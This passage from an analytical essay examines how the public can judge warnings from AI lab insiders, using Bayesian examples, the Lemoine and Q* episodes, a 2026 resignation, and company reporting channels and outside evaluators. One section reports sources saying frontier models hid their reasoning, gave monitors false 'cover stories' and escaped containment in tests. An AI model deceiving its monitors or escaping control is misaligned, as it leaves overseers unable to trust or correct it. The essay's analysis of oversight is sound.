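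Achiam's objection is strongest where no adequate process exists, since the signatories would then let each employee go straight to the public. At the time, Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its scaling policy, and OpenAI had also created a hotline. A hotline that reaches only the company would not meet the signatories' standard, which also requires a channel to regulators and independent experts. The letter also has no separate exception for information hazards. An explicit rule against publishing material that could help an attacker would have addressed much of his concern without protecting companies from embarrassment.

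Achiam's narrower alternative also has a drawback, because warnings without confidential facts tend to be vague. Platformer complained that the people who sign such letters don't connect their general fears to particular products and decisions. An employee who may say only that "safety is getting too little attention" can hardly make that connection.

Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thought the fourth principle fell well short of carte blanche but still went too far, partly because he doubted that any company could credibly promise not to retaliate. He thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. Beyond that, he thought an employee who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences. Those consequences would keep the threshold high by deterring people who are only mildly convinced, but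 they would also deter a wealthy employee less than one with a mortgage, even if the wealthy employee had more doubts.

### What happened to the understanding about trust

In October 2025 Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, had accused OpenAI of using a subpoena to intimidate Encode while it was working on SB 53. OpenAI replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that it wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Achiam wrote that this "doesn’t seem great", and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so, as Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

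He revealed no secrets when he criticized the company's legal tactics, so he kept to the rule he had defended in 2024. Yet he thought the criticism might end his career, which suggests that the freedom to speak was less secure than he had made it sound. In 2024, however, he had been talking about the freedom to discuss the dangers of AI, which a company may tolerate more readily than criticism of its legal tactics.

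By the summer of 2026, lab leaders were warning the public alongside their staff. Achiam signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* that July, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive signed it. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories. Nearly a quarter of them (267) stayed anonymous, even though some of their bosses had signed.

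A letter like that lets insiders discover how many colleagues share an opinion, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. It works because the opinion is not a secret. Five engineers who know about a missing test can't circulate a petition asking whether to reveal it, because the petition itself would tell everyone who received it that the test is missing.

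## How can outsiders tell a sound warning from a false alarm?

An insider who goes public has to convince people who can't see inside the lab. Outsiders could check the warning most easily if it came with the test log, the model's name and an account of what went wrong. But the log is confidential, and the account might help an attacker. If the insider leaves these details out, nobody outside the lab can confirm or refute the warning.

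Some concerns, such as the engineer's note about the skipped test, avoid this dilemma. A claim that a new model deceives its testers is much harder to handle, because the evidence consists of transcripts and test methods that the lab has good reasons to protect. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but said members of Congress needed to hear them anyway.

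Vague warnings also tend to leave people's beliefs unchanged. Platformer expected people who already feared AI to take the 2024 letter on the right to warn as proof that insiders were worried too, and people who didn't to see it as one more alarm without evidence.

### What one warning is worth

Outsiders can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, to work out how far a warning should change their minds. Suppose the chance of a serious hidden danger at a lab is 10 per cent before anyone speaks. Suppose also that an insider has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger is real, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't, perhaps because they have misread a result. Out of 1,000 such labs, 100 have the danger, and insiders at 60 of those give a warning. Insiders at 90 of the 900 safe labs give one too. That makes 150 warnings, of which 60 are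 right, so a single warning raises the chance of danger from 10 to 40 per cent.

Suppose a second insider, who has studied the evidence separately, also gives a warning. That happens at 36 of the 60 dangerous labs and 9 of the 90 safe ones, so the chance of danger rises to 36 in 45, or 80 per cent. If the second insider had only repeated the first one's post, the chance would stay at 40 per cent, because repetition is just as likely at a safe lab as at a dangerous one.

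Suppose the chance of danger is 10 per cent, and an insider has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. A warning would then raise the chance of danger to 40 per cent, and one insider's silence would lower it to about 5 per cent. If fear of dismissal halved both chances of a warning, a warning would still raise the chance of danger to 40 per cent, because its strength depends on the ratio between the two rather than on how often insiders speak. Silence would be less reassuring, lowering the chance of danger only to about 8 per cent.

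The number of people who could have spoken also matters. If twenty insiders at a safe lab each have a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them will. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. An outsider who knows only that somebody at a lab of this size has given a warning should raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 10 per cent to just 11 per cent.

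A checkable detail can be almost as informative as a second witness, and it can also provide evidence that the lab is safe. Suppose the first insider names a test, and journalists ask the lab for the record. Assume a lab with the reported danger can produce a convincing record 5 per cent of the time, and a safe lab 80 per cent. The chance of danger then rises from 40 to 76 per cent if the lab can't produce one, and falls to 4 per cent if it can.

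These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. An outsider can still ask how likely the same warning would be if nothing were wrong.

### Two older alarms

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing the model for discriminatory language, and it produced statements that it was a person and feared being switched off. He had already taken his conclusion to Google's managers, who rejected it. Google said ethicists and technical staff had reviewed his evidence and found it did not support his claim. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him in July.

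Lemoine published a long transcript, which gave the public far more detail than usual. He had joined several sessions together and edited his own questions for readability, but even an unedited transcript could not have shown whether the model felt anything. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can produce moving sentences about death whether or not it has feelings. The transcript was therefore about as likely in either case and should hardly change anyone's mind. Lemoine also told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, rather than as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

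In 2023 Google released the chatbot Bard, which at first ran on a version of LaMDA, and millions of people found that such systems will talk about their feelings when steered that way. Lemoine had treated this behaviour as a discovery about one model, but it turned out to be ordinary for many. Some researchers still take seriously the open question of whether any AI system could be conscious.

In the second case, Reuters reported on November 22, 2023, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. They had reportedly sent the letter before the board dismissed Sam Altman, who was getting his job back, days after the dismissal, when the report appeared. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the letter was one factor in the board's decision. Some staff apparently thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might be a breakthrough,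 because a model had solved math problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter. A source told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

Several of these points later became clearer, although nobody has published the letter. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project was real. In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and that September the company released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering. A law firm's review for OpenAI's board had meanwhile concluded that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development.

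The Q* story was therefore right about the research, probably wrong about the reason for the dismissal, and unsupported about the threat to humanity, at least from the model that existed then. Judging each claim separately would have let outsiders recognize an important advance in AI without also believing that the board had removed its chief executive to protect humanity.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

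Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, reached far more people than Lemoine or the Q* story's anonymous sources. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he considered Anthropic's efforts earnest, but he said no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

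Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces most of Coxon's thread on X. He wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and that the people building them believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives voiced this fear in private but toned it down for the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but felt trapped in a race. He wanted US labs to agree to slow down, raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and urged other researchers to demand different conditions.

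Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by resigning after four months, because staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

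Colleagues began to agree with Coxon in public that same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects further posts, including one from Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic and called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know what probability to put on extinction, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid every bad outcome at the current pace.

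Coxon's post had more than 150 million views after two days (Forlini, 2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's audience was readier to listen because most Americans had turned against new data centres that year. He also considers what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

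*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. They proposed a select committee on AI, a special session and a law requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. House Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. Coxon's posts may have drawn more attention to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI, but Sanders and a colleague had announced their plan for it the week before.

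### Testimony and forecasts

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure would do so later. The engineer, by contrast, reports a hidden fact about a test that somebody should already have run, and the right document could prove that report true or false. Coxon and the colleagues who supported him mixed reports, forecasts and moral judgements, and outsiders need to check each kind of claim differently.

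| Claim | Kind of claim | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI think it could kill everyone | Report of colleagues' beliefs | An anonymous survey of lab staff |
| Executives are more afraid in private than they admit | Report of hidden facts | Internal messages or other witnesses |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | Report on the state of research | A plan that outside experts can examine |
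| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Forecast | Predictions about what would happen first |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Moral judgement | Agreement on what a responsible company would do |

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a similar distinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, and treats Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he sees little reason to believe that these people understand much about how the world works outside their technical field. He also says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine that wanted power would go on to kill every human.

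The colleagues' posts are strong evidence for the first claim in the table, since each colleague knows what they believe. They are much weaker evidence for the forecast. Hubinger, Marks and Wang work at the same company and have probably read many of the same arguments, so their agreement is closer to one warning repeated than to three separate warnings. The belief was also not new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad.

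The claim about executives' private fears is harder to assess because, as Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out, nobody can verify it independently. Marks's remark about senior staff supports it somewhat. So does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". But Amodei said this on television, so it is weak evidence about whether executives speak differently in private.

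Insiders have an advantage in forecasting because they see models months before anyone else and know how fast the models are improving. This helps more with the early steps of a forecast than with the later ones. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) separates the prediction that dangerous capabilities will exist by 2030 from the predictions that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will then end humanity. Each step needs its own argument, and working at a lab doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how armies or governments would respond.

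The dates also differ. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, about 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for the ten years to 2036. People who merge the two statements may believe that Anthropic's experts expect a one in ten chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man wrote.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right to put the risk at 10 per cent and that a sceptic is right to put it at zero. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the sceptic will have predicted that with certainty and Hubinger with 90 per cent confidence, so the reader should lower the chance that Hubinger was right only from 50 per cent to 47. Davila Montenegro therefore asks forecasters to set out their assumptions and explain what evidence would change their minds. An insider could, for example,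 make predictions that people can check long before 2036, such as that by a certain date a model will do a month of research without help, or will hide its aims from a monitor in a published test.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang said the warnings were not grounded in science. That is a fair criticism of the numbers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, has called such figures a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). But Huang's 0% is also a forecast, and it needs at least as much evidence as a forecast of 10 per cent.

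In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days without supervision. He argues that the labs could stop developing these agents at almost no cost to their expected revenue. Whether or not he is right about revenue, his version of the warning is more useful to outsiders than Coxon's because they could test it more easily, by asking each lab how many such agents it runs and who watches them.

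### Is it a sales pitch?

Other sceptics question why insiders give these warnings. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth enormous investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. Huang also suspects ulterior motives, though he has a financial interest in dismissing the warnings, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

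These critics are saying that insiders would give the same warnings even if there were no danger. In the Bayesian example, if the chance of a warning from a safe lab were 60 per cent instead of 10, outsiders would learn nothing from a warning. A company's own announcements are open to this objection, particularly when it is about to sell shares to the public. The objection is weak against Coxon, who gave up his shares in Anthropic and left the industry. It is a little stronger against Hubinger, who still works there, but saying publicly that your employer has no plan for its central problem is unlikely to attract customers.

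Marcus believes that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money each time. A sincere warning could have that effect as easily as a cynical one. An insider who wants a slowdown should take this possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence for or against the danger itself.

### A farewell letter and two dozen sources

Seven months before Coxon, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team. In his letter to colleagues, reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, including himself and the company, to live by their values, and that staff faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He did not name a decision, a model or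 a broken rule. The letter ended with a poem, and he was thinking of studying poetry. PC Gamer called it one of the "wackiest" letters its readers would ever see.

People who mocked Sharma's letter missed a footnote saying that he had explained the pressures in more detail in two internal documents. One was about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds", and the other was about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. The public could not read the documents, but a director or an evaluator with access to private evidence could request both by title. That makes the letter a little easier to check than it seemed, although it may be unfair to judge it as a warning, because Sharma says he meant it as an honest goodbye.

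*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false "cover story". Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

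Readers could check part of Mills's warning. They already knew that the unreleased models were very capable, because an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that containment had failed at least once, because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. They could not check how often models hid their reasoning, in which tests, or how the companies had responded. Mills does not name the models or give any test results. An outside evaluator with access to the transcripts could probably check much of this without publishing them.

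Two dozen sources are far better than one, but they are not two dozen independent warnings, because several may have sat in the same meeting or heard about the same alarming test. Some sources for the article's account of the debates worked outside the companies, so they may have heard about the models second-hand. Readers also don't know how many people told Axios they were not worried. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. The article is strong evidence of a serious dispute, but weaker evidence about which side was right.

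The companies' replies help a little. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither statement contradicts the sources, and Anthropic's supports their view that the risk begins before release.

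### Unfounded, unproven and unwelcome

A warning is unfounded if it is false or goes well beyond its evidence, and unproven if the evidence that outsiders can see does not settle whether it is true. People who dislike a warning often call it unfounded when they can show only that it is unproven. Lemoine's claim was unfounded when he made it, because his transcript could not support it. Coxon's forecast is unproven, and so is most of what Axios's sources said about the models' behaviour.

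An unproven claim can be confirmed later. Microsoft at first denied Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 complaint about its handling of GPT-4. After The New York Times published the denial, the company acknowledged that it had tested an early version of the model in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Anyone who had dismissed the complaint as unfounded because of the denial would have been wrong. The complaint was also specific enough for Microsoft to investigate, which is a good reason to include one checkable fact even in a cautious warning.

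Whether a warning is unwelcome has no bearing on whether it is true. In October 2026 the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary", citing Coxon and Hubinger. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reports that Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. That is a reasonable question about the company's conduct. It could at most show that Anthropic should not be selling shares or building the technology, and it gives no reason to think the technology is safe.

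Some of the attacks on Coxon were of this kind too. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, says people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Even if Coxon had been one, Hubinger would still have confirmed what Coxon said about his colleagues' beliefs.

### Do warnings cause panic or wear out trust?

Moreno and Huang both assume that alarming the public does harm. Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that predictions of doom are "hurtful" and could scare young people away from college, but Scribner's account of the interview gives no evidence that this has happened. Forlini writes that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do, and presents this as the feeling of a reporter who covers AI every day. Solender's headline describes Congress as "gripped by AI panic", but the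 members in the article were proposing bills and committees, which is how legislators ought to respond to a possible danger.

The evidence that one warning weakens the next is equally thin. An unnamed senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, but that is one opinion, and the same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI. Coxon's resignation over safety drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's, which is not what we would expect if the public had grown tired of such resignations. The higher count doesn't show that trust has held up, because the audience had changed in other ways and many readers may not have believed the post.

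Sociologists who study disasters have generally found that mass panic is rare, and that frightened people mostly look for information and help one another. False alarms still do harm. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. A later study of Twitter posts found that expressions of anxiety rose during the alert and, for some users, stayed higher for days.

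False alarms may also make people ignore real ones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. Other studies of tornado warnings have found weaker effects or none.

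How well this applies to AI is uncertain. People know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, so they can learn which forecasters to trust. Many warnings about AI will stay unproven for years, and if a lab prevents the harm because of a warning, the insider who gave it can look wrong even though the warning was right. Including a date makes the problem worse. If the world has not ended by 2031, many people will probably remember Coxon as the man who said it would end by 2030, although he wrote only that it could.

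## How are private channels meant to work?

Insiders often have to leave their best evidence out of a public warning. A private channel is meant to let them show that evidence to someone who is allowed to see it, such as a compliance officer, a director or an evaluator working inside the lab.

### Five steps, five assumptions

The argument for reporting privately runs as follows for the engineer who found no record of a safety test.

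1. The recipient can look at the evidence itself instead of relying on the engineer's description. This assumes that the recipient can get at the records and understands them.
2. The recipient can correct a mistake before it spreads. If another team ran the test under a different name, one email may settle the matter. This assumes that the recipient checks honestly and tells the engineer the result.
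3. The recipient can fix a real problem, for example by having someone run the test or by taking the model out of use. This assumes that the recipient has both the power and the will to do so.
4. The recipient can shield the engineer. This assumes that the recipient can hide the engineer's identity from the people whom the report embarrasses, or can stop them from retaliating.
5. Nothing hazardous spreads. This assumes that the recipient keeps the information secure, and that nobody outside needs it in the meantime to protect themselves.

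If each of the five assumptions independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only 33 per cent of the time. A report can still do some good when one of them fails, for instance if a recipient with no authority over the model finds the missing record and reassures the engineer. The third assumption matters most when the danger is real, because secrecy mainly protects the company if nobody fixes the problem.

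An engineer who goes public depends less on any one recipient. Even if the lab's managers would have ignored the engineer, somebody among millions of readers may be able to put pressure on the lab. But the engineer gives up the chance to have a mistake corrected quietly.

Employees usually give the company the first chance to respond. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the matter internally. AIWI expects AI researchers to do the same, since their work is largely discussing problems with colleagues. Transformer says good channels could act as a "pressure valve", letting a company deal with trouble early and giving staff less reason to take their documents elsewhere.

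### Hotlines

A hotline is usually a website or telephone line, often run by an outside firm. Someone who reports anonymously typically gets a case number and a password, and can log in later to answer questions. OpenAI opened its 24-hour Integrity Line in April 2024. According to AIWI, Anthropic uses a tool from the compliance company NAVEX for anonymous reports about its scaling policy.

An anonymous report is much more useful if the compliance team can ask the sender questions. If an engineer writes only that "a new model went into use without a required test", the team may not know which model to check. But each answer also narrows the list of people who could have written the report. Perhaps 400 people can read the test log, 60 of them have used the new model, and four of those opened the log on Tuesday. An engineer who mentions using the model and checking the log on Tuesday has cut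 the number of suspects from 400 to four.

In its 2024 policy, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the hotline. In the 2026 version, OpenAI omits that prohibition and says instead that it has no way to use the hotline's metadata to identify the reporter. A technical barrier is probably harder to get around than a rule, but it won't stop a manager from guessing the reporter's identity from what the report contains.

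### Directors and auditors

OpenAI lets its compliance team decide which safety concerns to pass on to the board. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to update the board every quarter on reports that staff may have broken the policy, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. It also promises to tell the board promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The quarterly updates should make it harder for an executive to suppress a report, but a board that meets four times a year would be slow to address problems with a model already in use.

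Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules, and in many companies they report to a board committee as well as to management. They can protect a source in a way that a hotline can't. If an auditor checks the test records for every model the lab has used that year, managers have no particular reason to think somebody complained about one of them.

Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it kept its scaling policy's main procedural commitments. Such a review might find a missing test without any employee having to report it, but perhaps not until eleven months after the test was due.

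### Lawyers and second opinions

A lawyer whom the engineer hires must generally keep their conversations confidential. The lab's own lawyers represent the lab rather than the engineer. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, that company lawyers who receive a complaint have to act in the company's interest. AIWI helps insiders find an independent lawyer who will work for free.

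The lawyer may advise the engineer to tell people in a different order. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the securities regulator, so someone who has told only their employer doesn't qualify. If the concern involves misleading investors, the lawyer might therefore suggest contacting the regulator before telling the company, or on the same day. The lawyer can also submit the report without naming the engineer.

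Most lawyers can't tell an engineer whether a missing test is dangerous. AIWI's Third Opinion service is meant for such questions. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information, chooses independent experts together with AIWI, and consults them anonymously through a secure platform.

The engineer might ask, "How much harm could a model do in two weeks if it can edit a company's code and nobody has tested whether it evades monitoring? What innocent explanations should I rule out?" An expert could answer both questions without knowing the lab's name. The engineer might then learn that the concern is minor, or that it can't wait for a quarterly board meeting.

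The experts can't see the log, so they can correct the engineer's judgement but not factual mistakes. Even a general question may also identify the lab if only one lab has promised a particular test. An employee who has seen a model do something entirely new may not be able to ask about it without revealing it.

### Reports that wait for a second witness

All the channels above require someone to be the first to report. Ayres and Unkovic proposed a way around this in *Information Escrows* (2012). In their main example, a victim of sexual harassment gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, the escrow agent, who keeps it sealed and forwards it to the authorities only after receiving at least one more complaint about the same person.

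Women in Astronomy (2014), a blog post on the proposal, explains that the first person to accuse someone is likely to face the strongest attacks and can't be sure that anyone else will come forward. If others do follow, the accused can say that they copied the first complaint. With an escrow, neither of two witnesses has to go first, and if each wrote a dated report before learning of the other, it is much harder to accuse either of copying.

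Suppose four employees have each noticed that a lab skipped a test, and each has a 10 per cent chance of speaking up alone. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66 per cent, so somebody speaks in 34 per cent of cases. Now suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of depositing a sealed report, because that feels safer. Nobody deposits one in 13 per cent of cases, and exactly one person does in 35 per cent. In the remaining 52 per cent, at least two reports match and the agent releases them.

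The advantage depends on how many people know.

| Number of witnesses | Somebody speaks alone | At least two sealed reports match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 34% | 52% |
| 8 | 57% | 89% |

The escrow never passes on a sole witness's report, however serious the danger. Even with four witnesses, there is a 35 per cent chance that only one will file a report and nobody will act on it. The escrow also has to make people much more willing to come forward. With four witnesses, it does better than relying on individuals to speak up alone only if each would deposit a report at least 30 per cent of the time, three times as often as they would speak up alone.

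Waiting for a match also reduces false alarms. If no test is missing, but each of four employees has an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading the log and reporting a missing test, the chance of a false alarm is 19 per cent when one report is enough and about 1 per cent when two are needed. Waiting would not catch a shared error, such as four people misreading the same badly labelled column.

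An escrow for AI labs would be harder to run than one for harassment. Two complaints about the same man clearly match, but two engineers might describe the same problem differently, one as a missing test and the other as a gap in monitoring. To make matching easier, the agent could ask for a few standard details, such as the lab, the model and the promise the lab broke. Limiting reports to these details would also reduce the damage if somebody stole them, since a database of unsolved dangers at frontier labs would be a valuable target. To protect sole witnesses, the agent could ask each depositor after, say, 30 days whether to send the report on alone. An escrow is the wrong channel for a danger that can't wait that long.

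Ayres and Unkovic also describe escrows that reveal each side's interest only if the other shares it, which might suit engineers who want to know whether their colleagues also favour disclosure.

### What labs promise their staff

A company's reporting policy determines how much of this an employee can count on. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish one, in October 2024. Anthropic published a narrower one about a year later, on breaches of its scaling policy. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one.

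| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, scaling policy reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct, including breaches of AI safety rules | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern about harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected breaches of the scaling policy |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who looks into it | Company staff | Company staff | The executive in charge of the scaling policy, or another recipient |
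| Deadlines | None | For misconduct, a target of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days for an update | "Promptly" |
| Routes outside the company | Government agencies | Government agencies and legislators, without telling OpenAI first | None named in the scaling policy |

The engineer's report could fit either of OpenAI's current categories, which the company handles differently. It counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, and noncompliance with its safety framework as a safety concern. In a misconduct case, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The company says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and tells the reporter when the review is over. The two-day and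 30-day deadlines appear only in the section on misconduct.

So the engineer would get the stronger process by alleging that colleagues skipped the test on purpose, but the engineer doesn't know whether they did. OpenAI says it has the separate process because safety concerns often need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That makes sense for an argument about how risky a model is, but less sense for a missing test, because an investigator could establish whether the test took place.

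At Anthropic, the engineer would first need to check whether the scaling policy required the test. If it didn't, the engineer would need to use another company policy, and the others were not public when AIWI assessed the scaling policy.

At both companies, everyone who would investigate the engineer's report works for the company or sits on its board. Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2024 arrangements because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI's 2026 policy puts the compliance team in charge, but AIWI found it unclear how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives. Anthropic lets staff choose between recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the person in charge of the scaling policy. A report about that person goes to a board member.

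AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, and judged that the new one fully or partly met eight of them. AIWI still found no way for a reporter to appeal, which is a common gap. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies, and none earned a point for appeals or for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days. Only one earned any points for promising feedback within three months. These scores predate OpenAI's new deadlines.

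OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who report to outside authorities, and its list of those authorities includes Congress, the securities regulator and the California Attorney General. The list does not include journalists, and the same policy counts leaks to the media as misconduct. The list also does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, so the promise does not clearly protect an employee who takes a concern to one. That gap looks more serious after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who says the company attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR.

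Staff at other labs have less published guidance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own. Google's general code of conduct sets out where employees and contractors can take concerns and includes a promise of no retaliation. Google gave the institute more detail about its investigations in a survey. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI reported having an unpublished policy, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. Meta had not published a policy by January 2026 either.

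AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a 2026 review of what seven frontier labs had disclosed, found that the channels differed widely in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of whoever reviews a report. AIWI argues that companies have no good reason to keep their policies secret, since the policies contain procedures and guarantees rather than trade secrets. It also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. That seems right, because employees may not use a hotline even if its policy is good.

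### Evaluators inside the building

An outside evaluator can look at a lab's evidence without working for the lab. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

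In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

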